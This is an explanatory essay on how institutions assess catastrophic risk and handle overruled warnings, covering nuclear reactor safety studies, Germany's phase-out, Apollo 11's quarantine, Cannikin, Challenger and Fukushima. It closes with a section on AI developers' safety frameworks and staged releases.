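The 1 in 100 for the cooling system would come from a *fault tree*, which works backwards from a failed system to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause the failure. If cooling fails only when two pumps both fail, and each fails 1 time in 10, the chance is 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100. But this assumes that the pumps fail independently. If there is also a 1 in 20 chance of a *common cause failure*, in which a single event such as a flood disables both pumps, then cooling fails about 6 per cent of the time and a meltdown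 is six times as likely. In 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner had not acted on an estimate of how high a tsunami might reach.

### The 1975 Reactor Safety Study

A government study in 1957 estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. The Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in 1975. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), by the NRC's historian, recounts that some officials wanted a new study to prove reactors safe.

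The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took 60 people three years. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it. His team put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 a year for the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by about 1980. They thought most melts would kill nobody. They estimated that an accident killing 1,000 or more people would happen at one of the 100 reactors about once in a million years, as rarely as a meteor would kill 1,000 people in an American city.

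The meteor comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident. Elsewhere in the summary, the team estimated that an accident with a one in a million chance per reactor per year would cause about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. The total could reach thousands.

The core-melt figure also went far beyond what experience could confirm. American commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. Even if the true chance had been 1.5 per cent a year, 300 times the team's figure, there would have been a 5 per cent chance of a record that clean:

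0.985^200 ≈ 0.05

Everything below that level depended on the event trees being complete and the failure rates being right. The team conceded that nobody could prove they had included every possible accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one. Their charts showed the probabilities as uncertain by a factor of five in either direction.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

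After a congressman, Morris Udall, complained about the study's summary, the NRC asked seven outside experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. Some of its assumptions exaggerated the danger, such as those that made little allowance for operators improvising in an emergency. Others understated it, particularly in the treatment of common cause failures. But the reviewers were certain that the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error because of thin data and poor statistics. They also found the calculations very hard to follow and therefore difficult to check.

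The nuclear industry's reply was more favourable to the study but agreed that it had understated the uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study had most likely made reactors look 12 times as dangerous as they were, and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

Lewis and his colleagues nevertheless praised event and fault trees as the best available tools, and wanted the NRC to use them more. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that these methods could ever show with high confidence that a meltdown was much less likely than the limit set by experience. The same doubt applies to the safety arguments for colliders, because the models behind them could be wrong.

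In January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement withdrawing the agency's endorsement of the summary (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable, though its staff could still use the methods to compare designs or hazards.

On 28 March, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators had misread their instruments and cut back the emergency supply. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this finding.

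The accident therefore restored the reputation of the team's method, but not of its estimate that a reactor had a one in 20,000 chance of melting down each year. American reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years, so if the estimate was right, the chance of a meltdown by that point was only about 2 per cent. A single accident can't show how far wrong the estimate was, but it made the estimate harder to believe. The accident was consistent with the team's other prediction, that a typical meltdown would kill few people or none, since nobody died at the time and later studies found little effect on health. According to the NRC's historian, risk assessment became more useful once officials stopped trying to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies and used it to find weaknesses.

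### Austria's vote on Zwentendorf

Austria's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, was finished and ready for fuel by 1978. The government had started a public information campaign on nuclear power in 1976, and the debate that followed led to large demonstrations. Parliament then called a referendum on whether to start the plant. On 5 November 1978, 50.47 per cent voted against it, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million.

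Little evidence suggests that a probability figure decided the vote, and some people voted for reasons unrelated to safety. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who supported the plant, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no even if they favoured nuclear power. The margin was so small that these voters may have decided the outcome. Kreisky stayed in office and won the next election.

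The vote came almost five months before Three Mile Island, so it was not a reaction to a major accident. Parliament banned nuclear power in December 1978. Attempts to lift the ban faded after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Austria had spent 5.2 billion schillings on Zwentendorf, about €1.4 billion in today's money, and built a coal and gas power station nearby instead.

### Shoreham and the evacuation plan

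Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island, was nearly complete when the NRC, after Three Mile Island, began requiring operators to have an emergency plan for the surrounding population. In 1983 Suffolk County, where the plant stood, concluded that it could not evacuate residents safely. Long Island is narrow and crowded, and people living east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to reach the mainland. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county.

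The dispute over Shoreham was about what would happen to people in an accident, so the low probability of one did not settle it. Roberts (1986) noted in a White House memo, *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, that the NRC wanted an exercise to test the emergency plan and that the county refused to take part. This refusal helped keep the plant from having the safeguard it needed. The plant's opponents saw the refusal as an honest admission that evacuation was impossible, while its supporters saw it as a veto over a plant that federal engineers considered safe.

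The NRC later changed its rules so that a utility could submit its own plan, on the assumption that officials would help in a real emergency. By then the plant's owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, was in financial trouble and the state was threatening to take it over. The company agreed to sell the plant for one dollar. Six weeks later, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*, the NRC granted Shoreham a full operating licence. The American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham* reports that the plant had run only in tests, at 5 per cent of full power.

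The company had spent 22 years and more than $5 billion on the plant, and its customers bore much of the loss. The Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* reported that the agreement guaranteed rate increases of 5 per cent in each of the next three years, or nearly 16 per cent in total.

Shoreham is a rare case of an institution requiring a safeguard before allowing a finished machine to operate. But the NRC eventually relaxed the requirement, and the plant closed because of state politics and the company's finances.

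### Germany's reversal after Fukushima

In 2000, Germany's coalition government of Social Democrats and Greens negotiated a plan to close every reactor in the country by about 2022. In 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the deadline into the 2030s. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors offline. About 250,000 people protested in the weeks after the accident (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*). By the end of May, the government had returned to the 2022 deadline.

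That spring the German government's reactor safety commission reported that the country's plants were better protected than Fukushima against floods and power cuts. German experts had not found the plants to be more dangerous than previously thought. A separate ethics commission, whose members included church leaders and social scientists, recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. Chancellor Merkel, a physicist by training, told parliament in June that Fukushima had made her question how reliable risk assumptions and probability analyses were.

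Her concern about model error was reasonable. If engineers in a rich and technically advanced country could overlook a tsunami, German engineers might have overlooked something else. She also had a political reason to act quickly, because an important state election was due two weeks after the accident. Eight reactors closed permanently in 2011 and six more by the end of 2021. The last three got a short extension after Russia cut gas supplies, and closed in April 2023.

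### What the German closures cost

Jarvis and his co-authors estimated the effects of closing ten of the seventeen reactors between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and the output of individual power plants, then used it to predict each plant's output with and without the closures.

On average, the closures removed 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of it, with most of the rest coming from imports, gas and lignite, a dirtier form of coal. Jarvis and colleagues then estimated the extra pollution from each plant, the deaths it would cause and the cost of those deaths, valuing each life at $7.9 million:

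| Effect of the closures | Cost in billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution (about 1,100 a year) | 8.7 |
| Other illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| Higher operating costs, including imports | 1.6 |
| Lower accident risk and less nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | 12.2 |

These figures are from a working paper. The version published in a journal in 2022 reduced the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, though deaths from pollution remained the largest part.

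The number of deaths is uncertain because nobody can identify the individual victims. When the three economists used readings from pollution monitors near the power stations instead of reported emissions, their estimate of the cost of the deaths fell to $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 deaths a year. But the Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* notes that the figure of 1,100 excludes deaths in neighbouring countries.

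Other researchers have reached different totals for the whole period since 2011. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint, estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths, or roughly 500 a year. WePlanet, a campaign group that supports nuclear power, puts the number above 24,000 and wrongly calls this about six times the most pessimistic estimate for Chernobyl, since some estimates for Chernobyl run to tens of thousands. All of these figures depend on what would have replaced the reactors, and Germany could have closed coal plants first. Its coal plants also ran much less after 2017, so the average for the earlier years cannot simply be extended to later ones.

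Defenders of the phase-out argue that it encouraged investment in wind and solar power. When Jarvis and colleagues assumed a large increase in renewable electricity, their estimate of its cost fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion a year. Valuing each life at $3 million instead of $7.9 million reduced the estimate to $6.4 billion.

They also asked how likely an accident would have to be for the closures to be worthwhile. Running the reactors until 2032 would have saved about $250 billion over 21 years, and they took $750 billion as an upper estimate of the cost of Fukushima. The chance of a similar accident in Germany during that time would have to be

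250 / 750 ≈ 0.33

or one in three. For comparison, they cite research suggesting an even chance of an accident at least that large somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors, so its share of that risk over 21 years would be about 1 per cent or less. The lower costs in the journal version reduce the break-even chance to about one in ten at the bottom of the range, which is still far higher.

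An accident in Germany might have been worse than Fukushima, where the wind carried most of the fallout over the sea. But if the chance of an accident were 1 per cent, the accident would have to cost $25 trillion, several times what the German economy produces in a year, to justify an expense of $250 billion. The decision is hard to defend on expected costs unless one gives extra weight to disasters or thinks the accident estimates are badly wrong.

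In a 2015 survey, more than 81 per cent of German voters supported the phase-out. This may be because a meltdown has an obvious cause and identifiable victims, while pollution slightly raises the risk of death for millions of people. The four firms that owned the reactors had reason to object, since the reactors' operating profits fell by $1.6 billion a year. But they also owned coal and gas plants, which became more profitable, and this probably softened their opposition.

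Halting construction can also keep a technology expensive. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes a tenfold rise in the cost of building American reactors to safety regulation. It argues that builders then completed fewer plants and so had less chance to learn how to make them cheaper and safer. The estimate probably overstates the role of regulation, because poor project management and falling demand for new power stations also hurt the industry.

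### Which countries have changed their minds?

Several governments reversed course on nuclear power in 2025 and 2026. Their main reasons were energy security after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, climate targets, and rising demand for electricity. New estimates of accident risk played little part. How much nuclear power they can quickly restore depends on whether they still have usable reactors.

Belgium repealed its 2003 nuclear phase-out law in May 2025. In Spain, parties that favour nuclear power won the general election of 29 November 2026, putting the country's plan to close its plants in doubt. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) stresses that energy did not decide the election. Two years earlier, a representative of Spain's clean energy companies had told the article's reporter that Spain was following Germany.

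Switzerland also has working reactors, but banned new ones after a 2017 referendum. Its parliament voted to lift the ban in June 2026. *Switzerland heading towards referendum on construction of new nuclear plants* (Blackburn, 2026) reported that opponents planned to collect the 50,000 signatures needed to put the decision to voters.

Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. A referendum on restarting it failed that August because too few people voted yes, but a broader proposal to end the phase-out passed on 28 November 2026, with 7.4 million votes in favour and 4.6 million against (Joule Post, *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes*, 2026). The ballot question referred to using nuclear power to "revitalise the economy" (World Nuclear News, *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy*, 2026). Turnout was more than double that of 2025, partly because local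 elections were held on the same day. *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (Wu, 2026) reports that the opposition party behind the proposal emphasised the power needs of the AI and semiconductor industries. The closed plant could restart in about two years, but the government insists on assured safety, a solution for nuclear waste and social consensus first.

Italy abandoned nuclear power after Chernobyl and has had no operating reactors since 1990. In September 2026 its Senate voted 81–51 for a law allowing a return, but according to nuclear-news' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026), any new reactors are still years away.

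Austria has kept its ban for 48 years, and Germany had not reversed its phase-out by early December 2026. Engineers have been dismantling the closed German reactors, so most of the plants that Merkel's government shut down could not simply restart even if a future government changed the law.

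## When were warnings overruled, and what followed?

In four well-documented cases, qualified people warned of a disaster and an institution carried on. NASA opened the Apollo 11 capsule at sea in 1969 despite fears of lunar microbes, and the US government exploded its largest underground bomb in an Alaskan earthquake zone in 1971. Neither decision did the harm that critics feared. But the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, and three of Fukushima's reactors melted down in 2011, three years after the plant's owner had calculated that a tsunami could flood the site. The Fukushima accident turned Germany against nuclear power. In each of the four cases, the people who objected had to prove the danger, although the institution could instead have been required to prove that it was safe to continue.

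### Apollo 11 and the lunar quarantine

At a 1964 conference, scientists and officials advising NASA could not rule out life on the Moon. They recommended isolating returning astronauts for at least three weeks in case they brought back microbes that could infect people or spread through the environment. NASA built a laboratory in Houston to hold the crew and their rocks, but it also had to transport them there without releasing any microbes.

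NASA originally planned to have a ship's crane lift the sealed capsule out of the Pacific. According to the National Academies' *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory*, NASA learned in 1966 that no American aircraft carrier had a crane rated to do this in high seas with the crew inside. The sealed cabin would also have become dangerously hot. NASA therefore decided to vent the capsule to the air during its descent and let the astronauts climb out while it floated.

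NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015) describes the alternatives. A filter that trapped bacteria would have cut the cabin's airflow by about 83 per cent, and a fan strong enough to compensate would have added about 470 pounds. Wolf Vishniac, who represented the National Academy of Sciences on the committee overseeing the quarantine, suggested having swimmers attach a filter and fan from outside. NASA thought this too dangerous for the swimmers. Vishniac called it "irresponsible" to leave such a large gap in the barrier, and complained that the committee could not stop the programme.

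The committee had little power because its members had given it up. The US Public Health Service had legal authority to keep the astronauts and their rocks out of the country. But in August 1967, after 18 months of negotiation, the regulators agreed to act only on the committee's unanimous recommendation. NASA had a seat on the committee, so it could block a stricter quarantine, which would have disrupted its schedule.

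David Sencer, the committee's chairman, took the objection to the head of NASA in April 1969. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the Apollo missions, reports that the committee had considered recommending a delay to the first landing. Instead, Sencer asked for a filter on later missions, and on the first mission only if it would not delay the launch. President Kennedy had promised a landing before the end of the decade. NASA could still have met that deadline after a delay of a few months, since Apollo 12 flew in November, but it would have had little time for a second attempt if the first had failed.

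The environmental historian Dagomar Degroot found in NASA's archives that participants in the 1964 conference thought a quarantine would probably fail, Deccan Herald reported in 2023. They thought it could at best slow any lunar microbes down while scientists looked for a countermeasure. Inspections and tests in Houston later revealed sterilisers and sealed glove boxes that cracked, leaked or flooded. NASA still told the public that it could protect the planet. In Time's *Is the Earth Safe From Lunar Contamination?*, the microbiologist Martin Alexander said he had heard people in the programme remark, "Of course, it's a sham, but what else could we do?"

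NASA certified its own repairs to the laboratory, and the committee did not check them. Managers signed the last certificate less than 24 hours before the capsule landed. In the following weeks, 24 workers had to go into quarantine after contact with lunar material. Degroot, quoted by IFLScience, concluded that the quarantine looked like a success "only because it was not needed". The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) also judged it a failure, because any lethal microbes would have escaped in the Pacific and in Houston.

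NASA's managers put the safety of three astronauts, whom many of them knew, ahead of a danger that few of them believed in. Suppose that lifting the sealed capsule had carried a 1 per cent chance of killing all three, or 0.03 expected deaths. About 3.6 billion people were alive in 1969, so opening the hatch at sea would have been the worse choice if it raised the chance of killing everyone by more than

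0.03 / 3,600,000,000 ≈ 8 × 10^-12

or about one in 120 billion. Scientists had excellent reasons to think that the airless, irradiated surface of the Moon was sterile, but it is doubtful that they could justify that much confidence. In NASA's defence, a sealed capsule would have reduced the risk by less than it seems, because it would have delivered any microbes to a laboratory that leaked.

### The Cannikin bomb

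The US Atomic Energy Commission planned the Cannikin test to try out a warhead for shooting down incoming missiles. The plan, as the New York Review of Books described it in 1971, was to explode a five-megaton bomb at the bottom of a 6,000-foot hole under Amchitka, in the Aleutian Islands. The region has some of the world's largest earthquakes, and one in southern Alaska in 1964 had caused a tsunami that killed people as far away as California.

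Critics feared that the Cannikin bomb would set off a great earthquake. The Commission's environmental impact statement predicted no significant effect, citing a panel of its own consultants. But Russell Train, who chaired the government's Council on Environmental Quality, had privately reported a theory that great earthquakes result from a series of smaller shocks. Cannikin would shake the ground about as hard as a magnitude 7 earthquake, which might be enough to trigger one of magnitude 8 or more. Train thought nobody could yet calculate the probability of an earthquake or a tsunami.

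Train's memo stayed secret until the week of the test. Eight environmental groups had sued four months earlier and spent much of that time trying to obtain reports like his, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Project Cannikin and the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971). On 3 November an appeals court refused to postpone the explosion, although it had substantial doubt that the impact statement was adequate, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Committee for Nuclear Responsibility v. Seaborg* (1971). The Supreme Court heard the case on the morning of Saturday 6 November and refused by 4 to 3 to intervene, without giving reasons. The Commission exploded the bomb that afternoon, Washington time.

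Justice William Douglas, one of the three dissenters, wrote that the impact statement had deceptively presented expert opinion as unanimous. He wanted a delay long enough for the Court to hear the case properly. The law was meant to make the Commission disclose the dangers before it acted. Instead, the groups had to prove their case with evidence that the government was withholding, and they ran out of time.

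The government argued that waiting would harm national security. The missile that carried the warhead did not enter service until 1975, at a single base that the Army shut within months. A delay of a few weeks would therefore probably have done very little harm. The judges could not have known that, and they had little ability to assess the government's claim.

Cannikin caused no great earthquake or tsunami, though it killed hundreds of sea otters. Train had also warned that radioactive groundwater might reach the sea within ten years, far sooner than the Commission expected. Researchers sampled the surrounding sea in 2004 and found no sign of a leak.

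The Commission was probably right about the risk. Before a one-megaton test on the same island in 1969, environmentalists had predicted earthquakes or other disasters, and Time noted that none occurred. Even Train acknowledged that large natural earthquakes near Amchitka had not produced destructive tsunamis. But the Commission hid contrary opinions, so nobody else could check its assessment.

### The night before Challenger

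Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's two solid-fuel booster rockets in sections, and rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. Cold rubber springs back slowly, so on a cold day a ring might not close the gap that opened as the joint flexed at ignition. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers that a failed seal could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order".

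On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a freezing night at the Florida launch site. Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch with the booster seals colder than 12°C, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA's booster managers challenged the evidence, and one asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol asked to confer privately. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers approved the launch over the engineers' objections. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

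Boisjoly told the presidential commission investigating the accident that the engineers had been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe. Normally, NASA required its contractors to show that they were ready to fly.

Part of the problem was that the engineers presented their evidence badly. They concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and those included both warm and cold launches. The pattern is much clearer with the undamaged flights included. All four flights with seals at 17°C or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was

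(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

or about one in 300. These numbers could not show that a seal would fail completely, but they were a good reason to wait for warmer weather, probably for no more than a few days. The managers' annoyance was not entirely unreasonable, however. A new temperature limit would have applied to later winter launches too, and Thiokol was proposing it the night before a flight.

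### One in 100 or one in 100,000?

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. He wrote in an appendix to the commission's report that the answers ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, and that working engineers gave the higher figures and management the lowest. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

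The shuttles flew 135 times before NASA retired them in 2011. Two were lost, Challenger and then Columbia, which broke up on its way back to Earth in 2003. That is one loss in about 68 flights, which fits the engineers' figure far better:

| Chance of loss on each flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | About 1 in a million |

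Two accidents are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 500 flights to 1 in 20, and the risk changed as NASA modified the shuttle. But bad luck cannot plausibly explain the gap between the managers' figure and the accident record. The managers underestimated the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands, even though they knew the shuttle well and had already flown it 24 times.

### How a danger comes to seem normal

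The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the history of the seals for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that NASA and Thiokol had mostly followed their own rules, and had gradually come to accept damage that the design did not allow. She called this acceptance the *normalisation of deviance*, and rejected the explanation that managers had knowingly risked other people's lives.

The process began in 1981, when engineers found that hot gas had eroded a rubber seal on the shuttle's second flight. They calculated that the seal could lose considerably more rubber and still work, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. The next flights were safe, which seemed to confirm the analysis. When worse damage appeared, engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of the original requirement that there be none. Each increase in the damage they accepted looked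 small, and successful flights made further increases easier to justify.

Feynman criticised the same reasoning. When a ring eroded a third of the way through, NASA called this a safety factor of three. But the designers had not expected the rings to erode at all, so any erosion showed that the designers did not fully understand the joint. Feynman compared relying on earlier successes to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

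Vaughan's account explains why people who cared about safety kept flying, but it explains less about the evening before the launch, when Thiokol's engineers said they no longer accepted the risk and their managers overruled them. The theory fits Columbia better. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged the shuttle's heat shield on many flights, and NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in Columbia's wing.

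### The Fukushima tsunami estimate

The warning to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, came from a calculation rather than from past floods. In 2002 government experts put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more off Japan's north-east coast at 20 per cent within 30 years, according to Power Magazine. In 2008 engineers working for TEPCO used this assessment to estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. The seawall was 5.7 metres high, and the ground around the reactors was about 10 metres above the sea.

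Staff presented the result that summer to Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division. They told him that a new seawall might take four years and cost tens of billions of yen. Muto decided to ask a committee of the country's civil engineering society to study the method first, and the reactors kept running. TEPCO gave the figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of about that height flooded the plant.

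Experts disagreed about the 2002 assessment, so seeking a second opinion was reasonable, but running the plant unprotected while waiting for the answer is harder to defend. The assessment put the chance of such an earthquake on any given stretch of the coast at about 6 per cent in 30 years, or one in 500 a year. If every such earthquake near the plant would flood it, the annual chance of flooding was 40 times the chance of a core melt that the American Reactor Safety Study had estimated in 1975. Even if the assessment had only a one in ten chance of being right, the risk of flooding would have been one in 5,000 a year.

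A seawall begun in 2008 would not have been ready in time for the tsunami. TEPCO could have shut the reactors until it was finished, which would have been very expensive, or taken quicker and cheaper steps such as waterproofing rooms and putting spare generators on higher ground. At Tokai, down the coast, another company had raised a wall around its cooling pumps after a new local tsunami estimate. The work was incomplete when the tsunami arrived, and one pump flooded, but the others kept cooling the reactor.

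### What the Japanese courts decided

Judges have disagreed about whether TEPCO's executives should have acted. A criminal court acquitted three of them in 2019, reasoning that the estimate was not reliable enough to oblige them to stop the plant. One of the three died in 2024, and the Supreme Court made the acquittal of the other two final in March 2025, as SpaceWar reported.

In a separate case brought by shareholders, a Tokyo court in 2022 ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, believed to be the largest award in Japanese history, according to NEI Magazine. A higher court overturned the order in June 2025, finding that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*. In an AFP report carried by TerraDaily, the shareholders' lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, said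 that the ruling would make nuclear operators more complacent and that "no major earthquake has ever been accurately predicted in advance". His clients said they would appeal.

The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the government was not liable either, because the accident might well have happened even if regulators had ordered protection against the expected tsunami. The actual tsunami was larger and came from more than one direction. In January 2026 the court dismissed the appeals in nine more group lawsuits.

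Evacuees have had more success against TEPCO. One group reached a settlement in August 2026, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). A week later, Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reported that the court had awarded damages to 103 people but again cleared the government. TEPCO lost another case in Sendai on 16 October. Edaily's *日법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마원전 피해자 212명에 5억 배상* (2026) reported the most recent ruling on 28 October, in which a Tokyo court awarded 212 residents 63 million yen, or about 300,000 yen each. Japanese law makes nuclear operators pay for accidents whether or not they were at fault, so these awards do not establish that TEPCO was negligent. More than 22,600 people were still living away from their homes in May, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手*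 (2026).

### The objection of hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to think the outcome was predictable. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to judge the likelihood of various outcomes of an obscure nineteenth-century war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal. On average, being told that a particular outcome had happened roughly doubled how likely people thought it had been. Anyone who reads Boisjoly's memo today also knows what happened next, which makes it hard to judge how likely that outcome was beforehand.

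The warnings that people remember are also an unusual sample, because investigators look for the ones that came true. Few people remember the predictions of disaster before the 1969 test on Amchitka. Two disasters in four famous cases therefore do not mean that half of all overruled warnings come true, and the share could be one in ten or one in ten thousand.

This objection shows that an institution cannot stop for every warning, but some warnings are worth heeding even if most of them are false. NASA spent roughly $1.7 billion on a shuttle to replace Challenger. If waiting a day cost $1 million, a delay was worthwhile as long as more than

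1,000,000 / 1,700,000,000 ≈ 1 in 1,700

such warnings were right, without counting the lives at stake. NASA could not have grounded the shuttle over every part that might fail, because there were hundreds of them. But Vaughan notes that Thiokol had never before advised against a launch, so taking that advice would not have committed NASA to endless delays.

By the same reasoning, TEPCO should have waterproofed its generators in 2008 even if the estimate was probably wrong, because doing so was cheap. Whether it should have shut the plant is less clear, and the criminal court's verdict is defensible there. Briefly postponing Cannikin also looks worthwhile, unless the government's national security claims were sound. The case for delaying Apollo 11 is weaker than the quarantine's failures suggest, because a few more months might not have produced a laboratory that could contain microbes.

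As with the colliders, the harmless results of Apollo 11 and Cannikin are very weak evidence about whether the decisions were good. A bad result doesn't prove that a decision was bad either, since even a well-judged risk sometimes ends in disaster. It is fairer to judge a decision by whether the people making it had heard the best evidence against it and had compared the danger with the downsides of waiting. The decision to launch Challenger met neither condition. NASA's leaders did hear the objections to the Apollo quarantine, but the public, which shared the risk, got a false assurance.

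Disasters at least force institutions to correct their mistakes. NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after Challenger and redesigned the booster joints before flying again. Japan took its other reactors offline after Fukushima and began restarting them under stricter rules in 2015. The failures of the Apollo quarantine caused no disaster and prompted no similar response. The National Research Council did not draw lessons from them until 2002, when NASA was planning to bring back rocks from Mars.

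## What have AI developers done when they judged their own systems dangerous?

AI developers who thought a model was dangerous have usually restricted who could use it, added filters, and then released it or something similar, while continuing to build more capable models. In November 2026 Anthropic went further and delayed training its next model. Forecasters who studied the delay think it will hold back dangerous AI by only a few days.

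Some AI executives give very large probabilities of disaster, whereas the physicists who ran the colliders avoided giving any. Amodei told an Axios conference in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Earlier that year Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, had put the chance of "annihilation" at 20 per cent. Musk's figure is 200,000 times the one-in-a-million risk at which Posner calculated that the Brookhaven collider was not worth running. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, the median answer was 5 per cent for human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. These are personal judgements about loosely defined outcomes, and Amodei's "badly" may include many outcomes short of extinction.

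### GPT-2 and the 2023 letter

As early as February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text convincingly. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, a harm far smaller than a global catastrophe. OpenAI released a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then two other researchers had published a replica. OpenAI released its tool for detecting the full model's writing only when it released the model itself, and the tool missed about one passage in twenty.

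In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed its letter, including Musk, who set up xAI the same month. No leading developer agreed to pause. The institute wanted the time to be used to write shared safety rules, so here too the safeguard did not yet exist. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

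### How the safety frameworks work

Company safety frameworks, such as the if-then commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, are meant to settle in advance what a developer will do if its model may be dangerous. For example, a company tests whether a new model could help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon, and adds safeguards if it cannot rule that out. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy.

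The clearest case of a safeguard being ready before release is from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers, separate programs that scan questions and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic added them because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons, although nobody knew whether it had that capability.

Testing has not become easier. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It can therefore no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

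### How the commitments have changed

Anthropic has revised its standards as its models approached them. About a week before it activated the weapons safeguards in 2025, it decided that its security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting past the filters, and that a few employees able to steal the model would add little to it. That may well be right, but changing a limit just before having to meet it invites the suspicion that Kent wanted to avoid by setting limits early.

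The largest revision to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

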